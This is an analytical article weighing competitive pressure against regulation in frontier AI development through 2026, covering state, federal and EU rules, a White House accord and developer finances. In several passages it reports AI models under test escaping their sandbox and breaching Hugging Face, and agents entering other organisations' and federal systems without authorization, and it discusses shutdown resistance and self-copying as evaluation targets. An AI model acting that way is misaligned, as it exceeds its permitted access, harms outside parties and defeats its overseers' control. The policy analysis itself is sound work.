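# Regulation versus competition in frontier AI development: which force is stronger, and how to tell

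## The two forces, and what it would mean for one to win

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Few companies do this because it costs so much. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and the number of American firms building them at five to ten. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known.

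Frontier AI developers face two forces, competitive pressure and oversight. Competitive pressure is the gain a developer expects from being earlier or more capable than its rivals, and the loss it expects from being later. Oversight is any outside check that rests on public authority or that a developer has agreed with a public authority. It ranges from a duty to publish a document to the power to stop a model. Competitive pressure mostly favours speed, while oversight mostly favours testing, disclosure and sometimes waiting. People who ask which force is winning often mean different things, so the terms need to be clear before any evidence can count for either side.

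### From training to release

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets the weights. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a collection that covers nearly the whole internet. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the procedure strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. In 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported estimates that the phases after pretraining took 10 to 20 percent of the computing power, and many observers expected that share to grow.

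Access then widens gradually. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the process into three stages. During research, staff train and test the model in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. During internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. During external deployment, customers and the public can use it. A model must pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next, and the reviewers belong to the company or to its governing foundation.

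Developers use their newest models in-house for weeks or months before a possible release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues). Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes what can happen in that period. Staff often work with versions that lack the refusal training of the public product. The models may read company code, write experimental code and launch training runs. Some help build their successors, so choices at this stage affect the pace of later development.

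Harm can also start before a model is released. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that a test just before release cannot catch a model that misbehaves during training or internal use. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed such a case. Two models it was testing broke out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

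An outsider could intervene at several points along this path:

- before training, by demanding notice or a licence;
- during training, by inspecting the run or ordering a halt;
- at the start of internal use, by demanding a risk report or forbidding the use;
- before release, by testing the model, delaying it or refusing it;
- after release, by ordering the developer to restrict or withdraw it.

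The earlier points are harder to use. Users, researchers, journalists and rivals all examine a released model, and a regulator can learn from them whether or not the developer cooperates. Kwon and Casper point out that internal use produces no such signals. It may also have no clear beginning, since a developer can go from experimenting with a model to relying on it daily without any event that counts as deployment. They contrast this with nuclear plants, where inspectors work on site, and with medicines, where companies submit trial protocols before the trials begin.

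A rule also needs a trigger. Release is one option, but several laws and bills instead use the amount of computing that went into training. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this is a poor proxy. They point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but would almost certainly have fallen below a threshold proposed in California. They would place duties on the company instead, for instance once its yearly spending on AI research passes some level, partly because they think any dangerous properties will probably arise while a model is still in training.

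### Where the pressure to go faster comes from

Companies compete for customers and for the lead in research. Kwon and Casper expect competition over research to affect internal use of AI the most, because automating scarce expertise gives an advantage "too valuable to forego". Developers also compete for investors' money, because each must finance its next training run before that run earns anything. A company that seems to be falling behind will find it harder to raise that money.

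States also compete. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) recounts how President Trump ordered officials in January 2025 to end the previous administration's measures on advanced AI models, and how the AI Action Plan that July described the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance", chiefly against China. Opponents of an AI slowdown still point to this race.

### A ladder of oversight

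Oversight instruments differ in how much they let an outsider do. They can be ranked in five levels, from weakest to strongest: a voluntary pledge, a duty to disclose, mandatory testing without a veto, the power to block a release, and the power to block training or internal use.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is a voluntary pledge that creates no new regulatory requirements (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Much of the US government's own testing of models is also voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests advanced models, works through agreements with developers. An executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before it goes to its first trusted partners, but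 they can legally decline. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, by the law firm Taft, quotes the clause stating that the order may not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and send the state confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. Kwon and Casper found nothing in the statute that would let officials check whether a summary is accurate. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, is very similar.

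Illinois S.B. 315, which requires developers to have an outside party evaluate them, is the clearest example of mandatory testing. CSIS, a Washington think tank, lists the bill as recently approved in *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison that covers the period up to June 2026. Legislators in California and New York put the same requirement in their own bills but later removed it. CSIS also found that none of the newer state bills, including Illinois's, revives the shutdown requirement in California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

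The power to block a release belongs to the European Commission, the executive of the European Union. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has placed duties on the makers of the most advanced models, including a duty to notify the Commission once they know they are developing such a model. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to demand access to a model and fine its developer. Under *Article 93* of the Act, it can also require a developer to restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes this as the most extreme measure available. This power is weaker than a licensing requirement, because developers don't need approval before releasing a model. The Commission prefers to start with technical talks and use its formal powers only when talks don't settle the matter.

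The United States has no comparable standing power, but it improvised one in June 2026, when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export licence before any foreign person could have access to its Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic replied that it could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A customer sued, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority. Such letters usually concern shipments of chips to particular buyers, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of this one unprecedented.

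The United States has no standing power to block training or internal use, which is the top rung. In the European Union, such a power is at best untested. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats it as an open question whether the Act applies at all to a model that stays inside the company. The June order came close in one respect, since it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, but American staff could still use the models.

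Members of Congress have proposed ways to fill the gap. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced a bill to ban "superintelligence". The FRONTIER Act had not yet had a hearing in mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

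The AI Kill Switch Act, which was also in committee in late November, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. Despite that power, it mostly does not qualify for the top rung. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that it covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents that occur in structured testing. The Hugging Face breach began in such a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses of the next Congress, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found it unclear what form their AI effort would take.

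Height on the ladder measures legal power, not effect. Here, a rule binds if it makes a developer act differently than it would have without the rule. A veto that nobody uses or fears may have less effect than a request. In the same month as the order to Anthropic, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of vetted partners because the government asked it to. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) described the result as an "ad hoc regulatory environment".

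### What "winning" could refer to

One way to define winning is by how quickly the best models improve, whether or not the public can use them. If regulation were winning in this sense, frontier models would be improving more slowly than they would under competition alone.

Another is the care that developers take, meaning their testing, safeguards, and the staff and computing power they give to safety. The resources this takes can sometimes be estimated. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI extended its monitoring of models that use tools, which required extra computing estimated at 20 percent of the computing being monitored, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A company can spend more on care and still speed up if its capabilities and budget are growing fast enough.

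The remaining meaning concerns particular decisions about whether to start or postpone a training run, or whether to release a model or hold it back. These decisions are the easiest to observe, so they get most of the news coverage. But delaying a release doesn't necessarily slow the research behind it, because the developer can keep using the model in-house and training the next one.

Under all three meanings, the test is what the company would have done otherwise, so a cautious act alone does not show that oversight won. In September 2026 OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, saying that the model fell short on staying within the scope of its instructions. The company chose caution over shipping, but public authority may have had no part in that choice, since a company may also hold back a model because customers would dislike it or because its own staff object.

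The June order affected release, speed and care differently. The government prevailed on the release decision, as Fable 5 was offline for almost three weeks. It gained little on speed, because the order covered two finished models and did not limit what Anthropic trained next, although some foreign researchers temporarily lost access to their tools. The effect on care is harder to judge. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the department lifted the order after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for future models. Axios could not establish what Anthropic had changed, and the company might have done some of it anyway.

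### 2025 and 2026 in brief

- **January 2025:** President Trump orders an end to the previous administration's measures on advanced AI models.
- **August 2025:** EU duties for developers of the most advanced models begin to apply.
- **September 2025:** California enacts SB 53; New York's RAISE Act follows in December.
- **June 2026:** A US export-control order takes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline from the 12th; the government lifts it on the 30th.
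- **July 2026:** OpenAI discloses that models under test breached Hugging Face.
- **August 2026:** The European Commission's enforcement powers begin; OpenAI reports a two-week pause in some training.
- **September 2026:** OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra; six companies sign the White House accord.
- **November 2026:** Democrats win both houses of Congress.

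## The case that competition is winning

Someone can hold this view without thinking that AI executives are reckless or that officials are corrupt. It takes only ordinary incentives:

1. The first developer to offer a more capable model earns far more than one that follows later.
2. When a model causes an accident, its developer pays only part of the cost. Outsiders and rival developers pay the rest.
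3. Rivals are months apart, so a delay of a few months can cost a developer its lead.
4. Each developer therefore cuts the delays it controls, including time for testing.
5. Governments want the growth and the national advantage that the industry brings, so they weaken any rule that would put the delay back.

If all of this is true, competition has more influence than regulation over how fast developers move, and oversight survives only in forms that take little time, such as publishing a document or hiring an auditor. Developers may still spend more on safety, provided the spending doesn't delay the next model.

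### What a new model earns

The clearest figures come from Anthropic, which earns nearly all its revenue from AI and, unlike OpenAI, has had to publish its finances. It submitted its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) explains that customers mostly pay by use, which the company calls "pay-for-intelligence". Revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025, and reached $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. More than 80 percent of the latest quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

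That last figure needs care because Anthropic releases new models every few months and customers move to them, so young models would earn most of the revenue even if customers would happily have kept paying for the old ones. A more useful measure is what a developer loses when its newest models disappoint, and the third quarter of 2026 offers a rough test. Anthropic's revenue grew 145 percent in the second quarter and 47 percent in the third. thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* attributes the slowdown partly to models that users disliked at a time when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. OpenAI told investors that its growth had sped up after Astra's launch, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

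The test is imperfect because OpenAI had also cut some prices, Anthropic had data-retention issues with its Fable model, and no company can keep growing 145 percent a quarter for long. Still, both companies' figures moved in the direction one would expect if the argument were right.

Pricing also gives developers a reason to release new models. The price of AI text processing fell 97 percent between the end of 2024 and autumn 2026, according to Morningstar data that Yeni Şafak cites. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, freely downloadable models handled more than half of the text traffic in August, yet Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Customers evidently sent much of their routine work to cheap models and paid far more for capable ones.

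### How expected growth creates a need for the next model

Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 raised $81.3 billion, the largest stock-market debut on record, and a private sale of shares was to add another $26 billion (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation*, 2026). Buyers lined up for the private sale included Google, Microsoft and Nvidia (WGCU, *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO*, 2026). The share price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, more than 18 times its annualized revenue of $81 billion at the end of October. Investors would pay that much only if they expected sales to multiply.

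Anthropic has acted on the same expectation. Since late 2025 it has committed to at least $417 billion in rent for chips and servers, which it must pay however its business performs. That is about five years of revenue at October's rate. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that the company's amended prospectus put its total commitments, nearly all for computing, at $895.4 billion.

Because of these contracts, a developer needs a next model. It raises money by promising growth and uses that money to reserve computing power years ahead. It then owes the rent whether or not sales grow. Prices for older models fall quickly, so the developer has to sell a better one to cover the rent, and training a better one takes more computing power and more money. A developer that pauses training can still use the chips to serve customers, but it is then selling an ageing model against newer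 ones.

Anthropic tells investors much the same. It warns that its success depends in large part on continuing to develop the most capable models, and that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to competitors without such limits. Companies fill prospectuses with warnings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they are weak evidence of what managers believe. The business plan is better evidence. On thezvi's reading, it centers on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it.

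The financial pressure has limits, though. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the share sale, by thezvi's count, and spent nearly $9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to Khaleej Times, so a pause of some months would not bankrupt it. The founders also keep control through a special class of shares, so new shareholders cannot easily remove them for going slowly. For Anthropic, at least, the pressure is more about keeping its place among rivals than staying in business.

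### Who pays for accidents, and how close the rivals are

In July, OpenAI's models broke into another company, Hugging Face. Infosecurity Magazine counts four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models entered other organisations' systems without authorization. OpenAI's agents also accessed the websites of three US federal agencies, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet*. In each case, at least some of the trouble fell on people who had nothing to gain from the model. A company can lose no more than it owns, so in a large enough accident the developer would bear only a very small share of the damage. Anthropic's prospectus mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

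One company's mistakes also hurt its rivals. After the Hugging Face breach, members of Congress proposed bills that would cover every developer of advanced models, not just OpenAI. So a careful company gets only part of the benefit of being careful, and may face new rules because another company was careless.

The research institute Epoch AI estimates that freely downloadable models trail proprietary ones by about four months, Yeni Şafak reports. No paid model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has kept the lead for long. A company that waited 90 days while its rivals did not would lose three-quarters of a four-month lead, and a 30-day wait would lose it a quarter. If all of them waited 90 days, their order would stay the same, though they could lose ground to developers abroad whom the rule did not cover.

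A developer can sincerely want a common limit and still race until there is one, a pattern that formal models of races also produce. In mid-September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all supported a slower pace of development, as WLRN reported. This seems to count against the argument that competition is winning, because companies that wanted only speed would not support a slowdown. But according to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will not slow down on its own and wants a slowdown across the whole industry or none.

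### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The claim that governments weaken their own rules rests largely on two episodes. The first began in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called in the heads of Wall Street banks to warn them about Mythos's hacking abilities. The White House then drafted an order on government review of advanced models.

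An early outline of Trump's AI executive order asked developers for 90 days' access to a model before its public release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Trump was to sign the order on 21 May with technology executives present, but he cancelled the event, telling reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead.

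The available accounts give little detail about who objected. Defense One attributes the cancellation to industry complaints of overregulation, but names no company. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reports "notable internal pushback" even against the later, milder version. Trump is the only objector named in any of these accounts. Several companies had planned to send executives to the signing, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the eventual order. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Congress promoting a plan that included mandatory review of models. Lobbying by some part of the industry may have weakened the review, but it would be too simple to attribute this to the leading developers.

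Trump signed the new version without ceremony on 2 June. Its 30-day review is voluntary. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test that several agencies had 60 days to set up. The White House stressed that it was not overseeing all new models, saying that doing so would chill free speech and innovation.

The cut from 90 days to 30 matters less in law than it seems to, because O'Brien describes the May draft as voluntary too, so a developer could have refused either wait. But the cut does show how long a wait the government was willing even to request, and the president gave the race with China as his reason for requesting less. This supports a particular version of the claim about governments, in which the administration did not need pressure from companies because it already wanted them to move fast.

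### The White House accord of 29 September 2026

By late September the pressure for rules was much stronger. Several developers had disclosed that their models had reached outside systems, and the heads of the leading companies had publicly backed a slowdown. On 29 September Trump hosted a lunch for technology executives, and he and six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term his administration now uses for AI. Each company promised four layers of control, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* sets out from the text:

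- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats, and that keep it from hacking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and has problems fixed;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes the same check;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company acts on them.

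The accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks its promise, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard points out that it names no common auditor or standard testing method, and nothing in the four layers limits how fast a company may train models or how soon it may release them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had urged a slower pace that same month, signed the accord and told reporters it was only "a start". On the same day, OpenAI announced products meant to let AI work more independently, and news broke that it was seeking at least $30 billion from investors.

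The accord also had no dates until the administration's AI task force met the six companies on 3 December. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to set minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Companies are also due to hire them a month before the minimum standards, which are themselves internal, so at first an auditor may have little to measure a company against except the company's own plans.

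Even so, the accord could make companies more careful if some of them hire outside auditors only because they signed it. It is hard to tell how many of the six would do so for that reason. Anthropic, for example, had already said in its prospectus that it would accept outside evaluators inside the company. On speed, the accord is almost exactly what people who think competition is winning would predict. The company heads had just backed a slowdown when they met with the government, but the document they signed did not include one.

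### The Senate bill that failed on the same day

On the day of the accord, a Senate bill for mandatory reviews was blocked by a single objection. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, which fails if any senator objects. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected, as Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. The Senate never voted on the bill.

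The bill went well beyond the accord. It would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with enforceable technical standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). They would have had to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was under imminent threat. Cruz argued that the bill gave the board and the department too much authority and left the patchwork of state laws in place. He too cited the race with China. Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored the bill, asked whether companies heading for the largest share sales in history would regulate themselves at the expense of their value.

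One objection is weak evidence of what most senators want. Two weeks earlier, a Republican, John Kennedy, tried the same shortcut for a bill requiring developers to install an emergency off switch, and another Republican, Rand Paul, blocked it, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Support for some kind of rule therefore crosses party lines. But the slower route was also stuck. Cruz had been negotiating a bill of his own with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the talks were at a standstill on the morning of the accord.

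### Whether weak rules harden

The best objection to this case is that it is too early to judge oversight. Governments often begin with weak rules and strengthen them after officials learn how an industry works or something goes badly wrong. The Trump administration has taken two steps that a government interested only in speeding up the industry would not have taken. By June 2026 it was asking to see models before release, which led Warner to remark that it had "belatedly discovered the need to redo" what it had dismantled in its first year. It also demanded an export licence for two of Anthropic's models ten days after signing an order that ruled out licensing.

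The accord might develop the same way. It acquired dates within ten weeks, and its text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let Washington block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Industry leaders were already bracing for a Democratic Congress (Gold, 2026, *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington*), and voters elected one in November. Congress can also move quickly when frightened, as it did in the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic (Business Standard, 2026, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing*).

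Defenders of the pessimistic view can reply that rules can weaken as well as harden. The June order forbids moving from voluntary review to licensing, so officials who wanted licensing would need a new order or a new law. The September draft in the Senate and the House package would both override state AI laws. The House package would suspend state rules on how companies build models, initially for three years, though Congress could renew the suspension. A federal law could thus replace state requirements that already apply with federal ones that are stronger on paper but slower to take effect. The bills are also moving slowly. Saxena reported that eleven cleared a House committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

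They can also point to timing. If most of a developer's revenue comes from models under six months old, then the products on sale when officials start drafting a rule will mostly be obsolete when it takes effect. The rule would still cover every later model, so the timing argument has force only if the period before the rule takes effect is itself dangerous, or if developers gain a lead in that period that no later rule could undo. People who expect the serious risks to be a decade away can accept rules that harden slowly, but people who expect AI systems to be building their own successors within a year or two can't.

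## The case that oversight is gaining ground

People who think oversight is gaining ground argue that the rules on frontier developers are already getting stricter, even if most are still weak. Governments are now drafting powers to block models and to limit how companies train them, and politicians who had resisted regulation are coming to support it because of accidents. On this view, the only open question is whether the rules will constrain developers in time.

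The emergency shutdown, or "kill switch", is the best example of oversight gaining ground. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, rejected a requirement for one when he vetoed SB 1047, and in June 2026 CSIS still found little support for it among interested parties. AI agents then carried out the Hugging Face breach and similar attacks. On 18 September Newsom told state agencies to work out how to require a kill switch, and CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) presents his order as a response to those attacks.

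Congress became more active over the same months. In early September, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reported that lawmakers were busy with other matters and the Senate was in recess. By 4 December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious bills that would let the government block dangerous models.

However, laws already in force are a better guide than proposals to what governments will do. Newsom leaves office in January and will probably run for president, so he can champion strong rules without having to pass them.

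### What the EU requires, and what the Commission can do about it

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act covers every provider of a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many kinds of task. The provider must document how it built the model, give businesses that build on it the information they need, adopt a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 also requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to test for dangerous behaviour, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft.

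The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk once training has taken more than 10^25 calculations. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, set its threshold ten times higher. CSIS concludes that the EU regime covers more models than any American state law and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. The EU regime does not require outside evaluators.

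The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to inspect models, pull them from the market, and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026).

The first serious test may be close. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as this month, over their agents' attacks on other systems. It had reportedly asked both companies in the autumn how they contain and test their models. The legal ground is uncertain because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the tests in question, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates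 OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). If they are right, the Commission can police only the models that Europeans use, which would exclude the experiments that led to the attacks.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the EU's AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026, delayed some of the Act's duties but did not loosen the rules that matter most for frontier training and release. Sceptics often cite it as proof that Europe is retreating, and it is fair evidence that the EU will delay AI rules when industry complains. It postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Those duties fall on companies that make or use AI applications in areas such as hiring, credit scoring and medical devices, so a frontier developer gains from the delay only if it sells such an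 application. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on schedule on 2 August 2026.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish frameworks and file risk summaries. They must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and the law protects employees who report dangers. It matters outside California because so many leading developers are there. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) counts the state and the federal government as the two jurisdictions best able to bind them.

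California's Attorney General enforces the law through civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. At October's rate, Anthropic takes in that much about every six and a half minutes. A penalty could still embarrass a company or alarm its customers, but the money alone would not change a decision about a model.

The duties are narrow too. CalMatters notes that the law sets a high bar for reportable incidents, such as deaths, injuries or an actual catastrophe, and that critics want it lowered to cover more cases like the recent hackings. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes the more basic complaint that a company that finds a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already on sale has no duty under SB 53 to reduce it. The framework a company publishes may also not be the one it follows. thezvi points out that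 Anthropic wrote a compliance document for SB 53 alongside its own safety policy, and suspects that developers will file one document to satisfy the law and follow another.

Supporters of a light approach see the law's narrowness as a strength. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that disclosure lets officials build rules around risks that have shown up in practice. From 2027 the state will publish anonymized summaries of the incident reports, which should help them do so. But the hackings became known without such summaries, and Newsom had already asked for stronger rules because of them.

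New York's RAISE Act gives developers only 72 hours to report incidents and, unlike SB 53, has no whistleblower protections. Governor Kathy Hochul's announcement of the law lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect only in 2027, according to Fox News' *AI raises the stakes for national security* (2026), so New York has not yet been able to enforce it.

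California's most visible legal action so far is a lawsuit that Attorney General Rob Bonta filed against OpenAI in November over cyberattacks by its agents. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the suit as an attempt to hold the company legally responsible and does not connect it with SB 53, the state's statute for frontier models. If the suit succeeds, ordinary liability law may prove more powerful than SB 53.

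### California's report of 18 November

Newsom's September order led to a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, by California's Government Operations Agency, its emergency services office and four outside experts. According to UA.News' summary, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials could order a shutdown only with compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that humans will lose control of a model. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could then ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger passed.

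The developer would have to act first, and the state would step in only if the developer failed to. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* reports that an order could stop a training run as well as a product, but that a model already running on independent outside servers would be hard to switch off. Companies would therefore have to rehearse shutdowns in advance, and outside evaluators would check whether a model could resist being shut down or copy itself elsewhere.

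The evaluators would have a much larger role than auditors do under the White House accord. The state would license them, set the minimum standards they test against, and see their findings unredacted. The report also raises the possibility that officials, not companies, would decide which evaluator examines which developer. That might matter because, as Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing in October, auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so that the labs keep working with them. Newsom had already signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026).

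Wiblin writes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that a developer would have to show that it complies, and that a court could forbid further development of the model until it did. Companies would also have to report any loss of control, whether or not it hurt anyone, and the usual deadline for reporting would fall from 15 days to two.

The most novel proposal concerns recursive self-improvement. Each company would tell the state every quarter how it divides its computing power, including the share that goes to AI systems doing AI research. The state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable. No American law now lets a government limit a developer's internal research in this way.

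A cap would be easier to write than to enforce. Drafters would have to define AI research tightly enough that a company could not simply relabel the same work, and a company that stayed within its share could still expand the research by buying more chips. The quarterly figures would be useful even if the state never set a cap, because officials now have no routine way to learn how much of a developer's research its models do.

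### The FRONTIER Act and its rivals in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists two more sponsors from each party. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the July text, explains that duties grow with a company's size. Any developer that uses more than a set amount of computing for training must disclose certain information and report incidents. The top tier, roughly five companies, must also retain a licensed evaluator for ongoing assessment.

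*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes the July bill's safeguards on the commerce secretary's emergency orders. A developer could demand a fast hearing at which the secretary must justify the order, and could then go to a federal court in Washington. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations would be crimes. No other federal official could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, so the bill would replace some improvised powers as well as add a standing one.

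Trahan has since revised the bill. The new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, according to Lau and colleagues, but Obernolte has not signed on to the changes. The bill has no binding federal safety standards, which makes it the least prescriptive of the three that Hashim and colleagues compare.

The other two go further. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before both internal use and release. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's capabilities grow or how many resources go into its frontier models, and require a given level of human oversight. In effect, CAISI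 could ban fully automated AI research. Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, but the secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately.

### Amodei's five principles for legislation

Anthropic's chief executive published his own outline on 30 November. In it, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as neither feasible nor desirable but argues that developers need to slow down enough to steer safely. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes the five principles:

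- risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally;
- independent testing, with government authority to block unsafe models;
- independent evaluators inside each company, with access like an employee's;
- a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor;
- safety thresholds that a company must meet before it advances further.

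The waiting period is the most concrete of these. If each model had to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to build the next, a developer could go through at most about four to six such generations a year, however good the models became at research. That would prevent many new generations from appearing within weeks but still allow very fast progress, which is why Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, called the proposed waits "too fast". Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to judging models case by case at all, because nobody can yet reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. They think companies might carry on as before, but with official approval.

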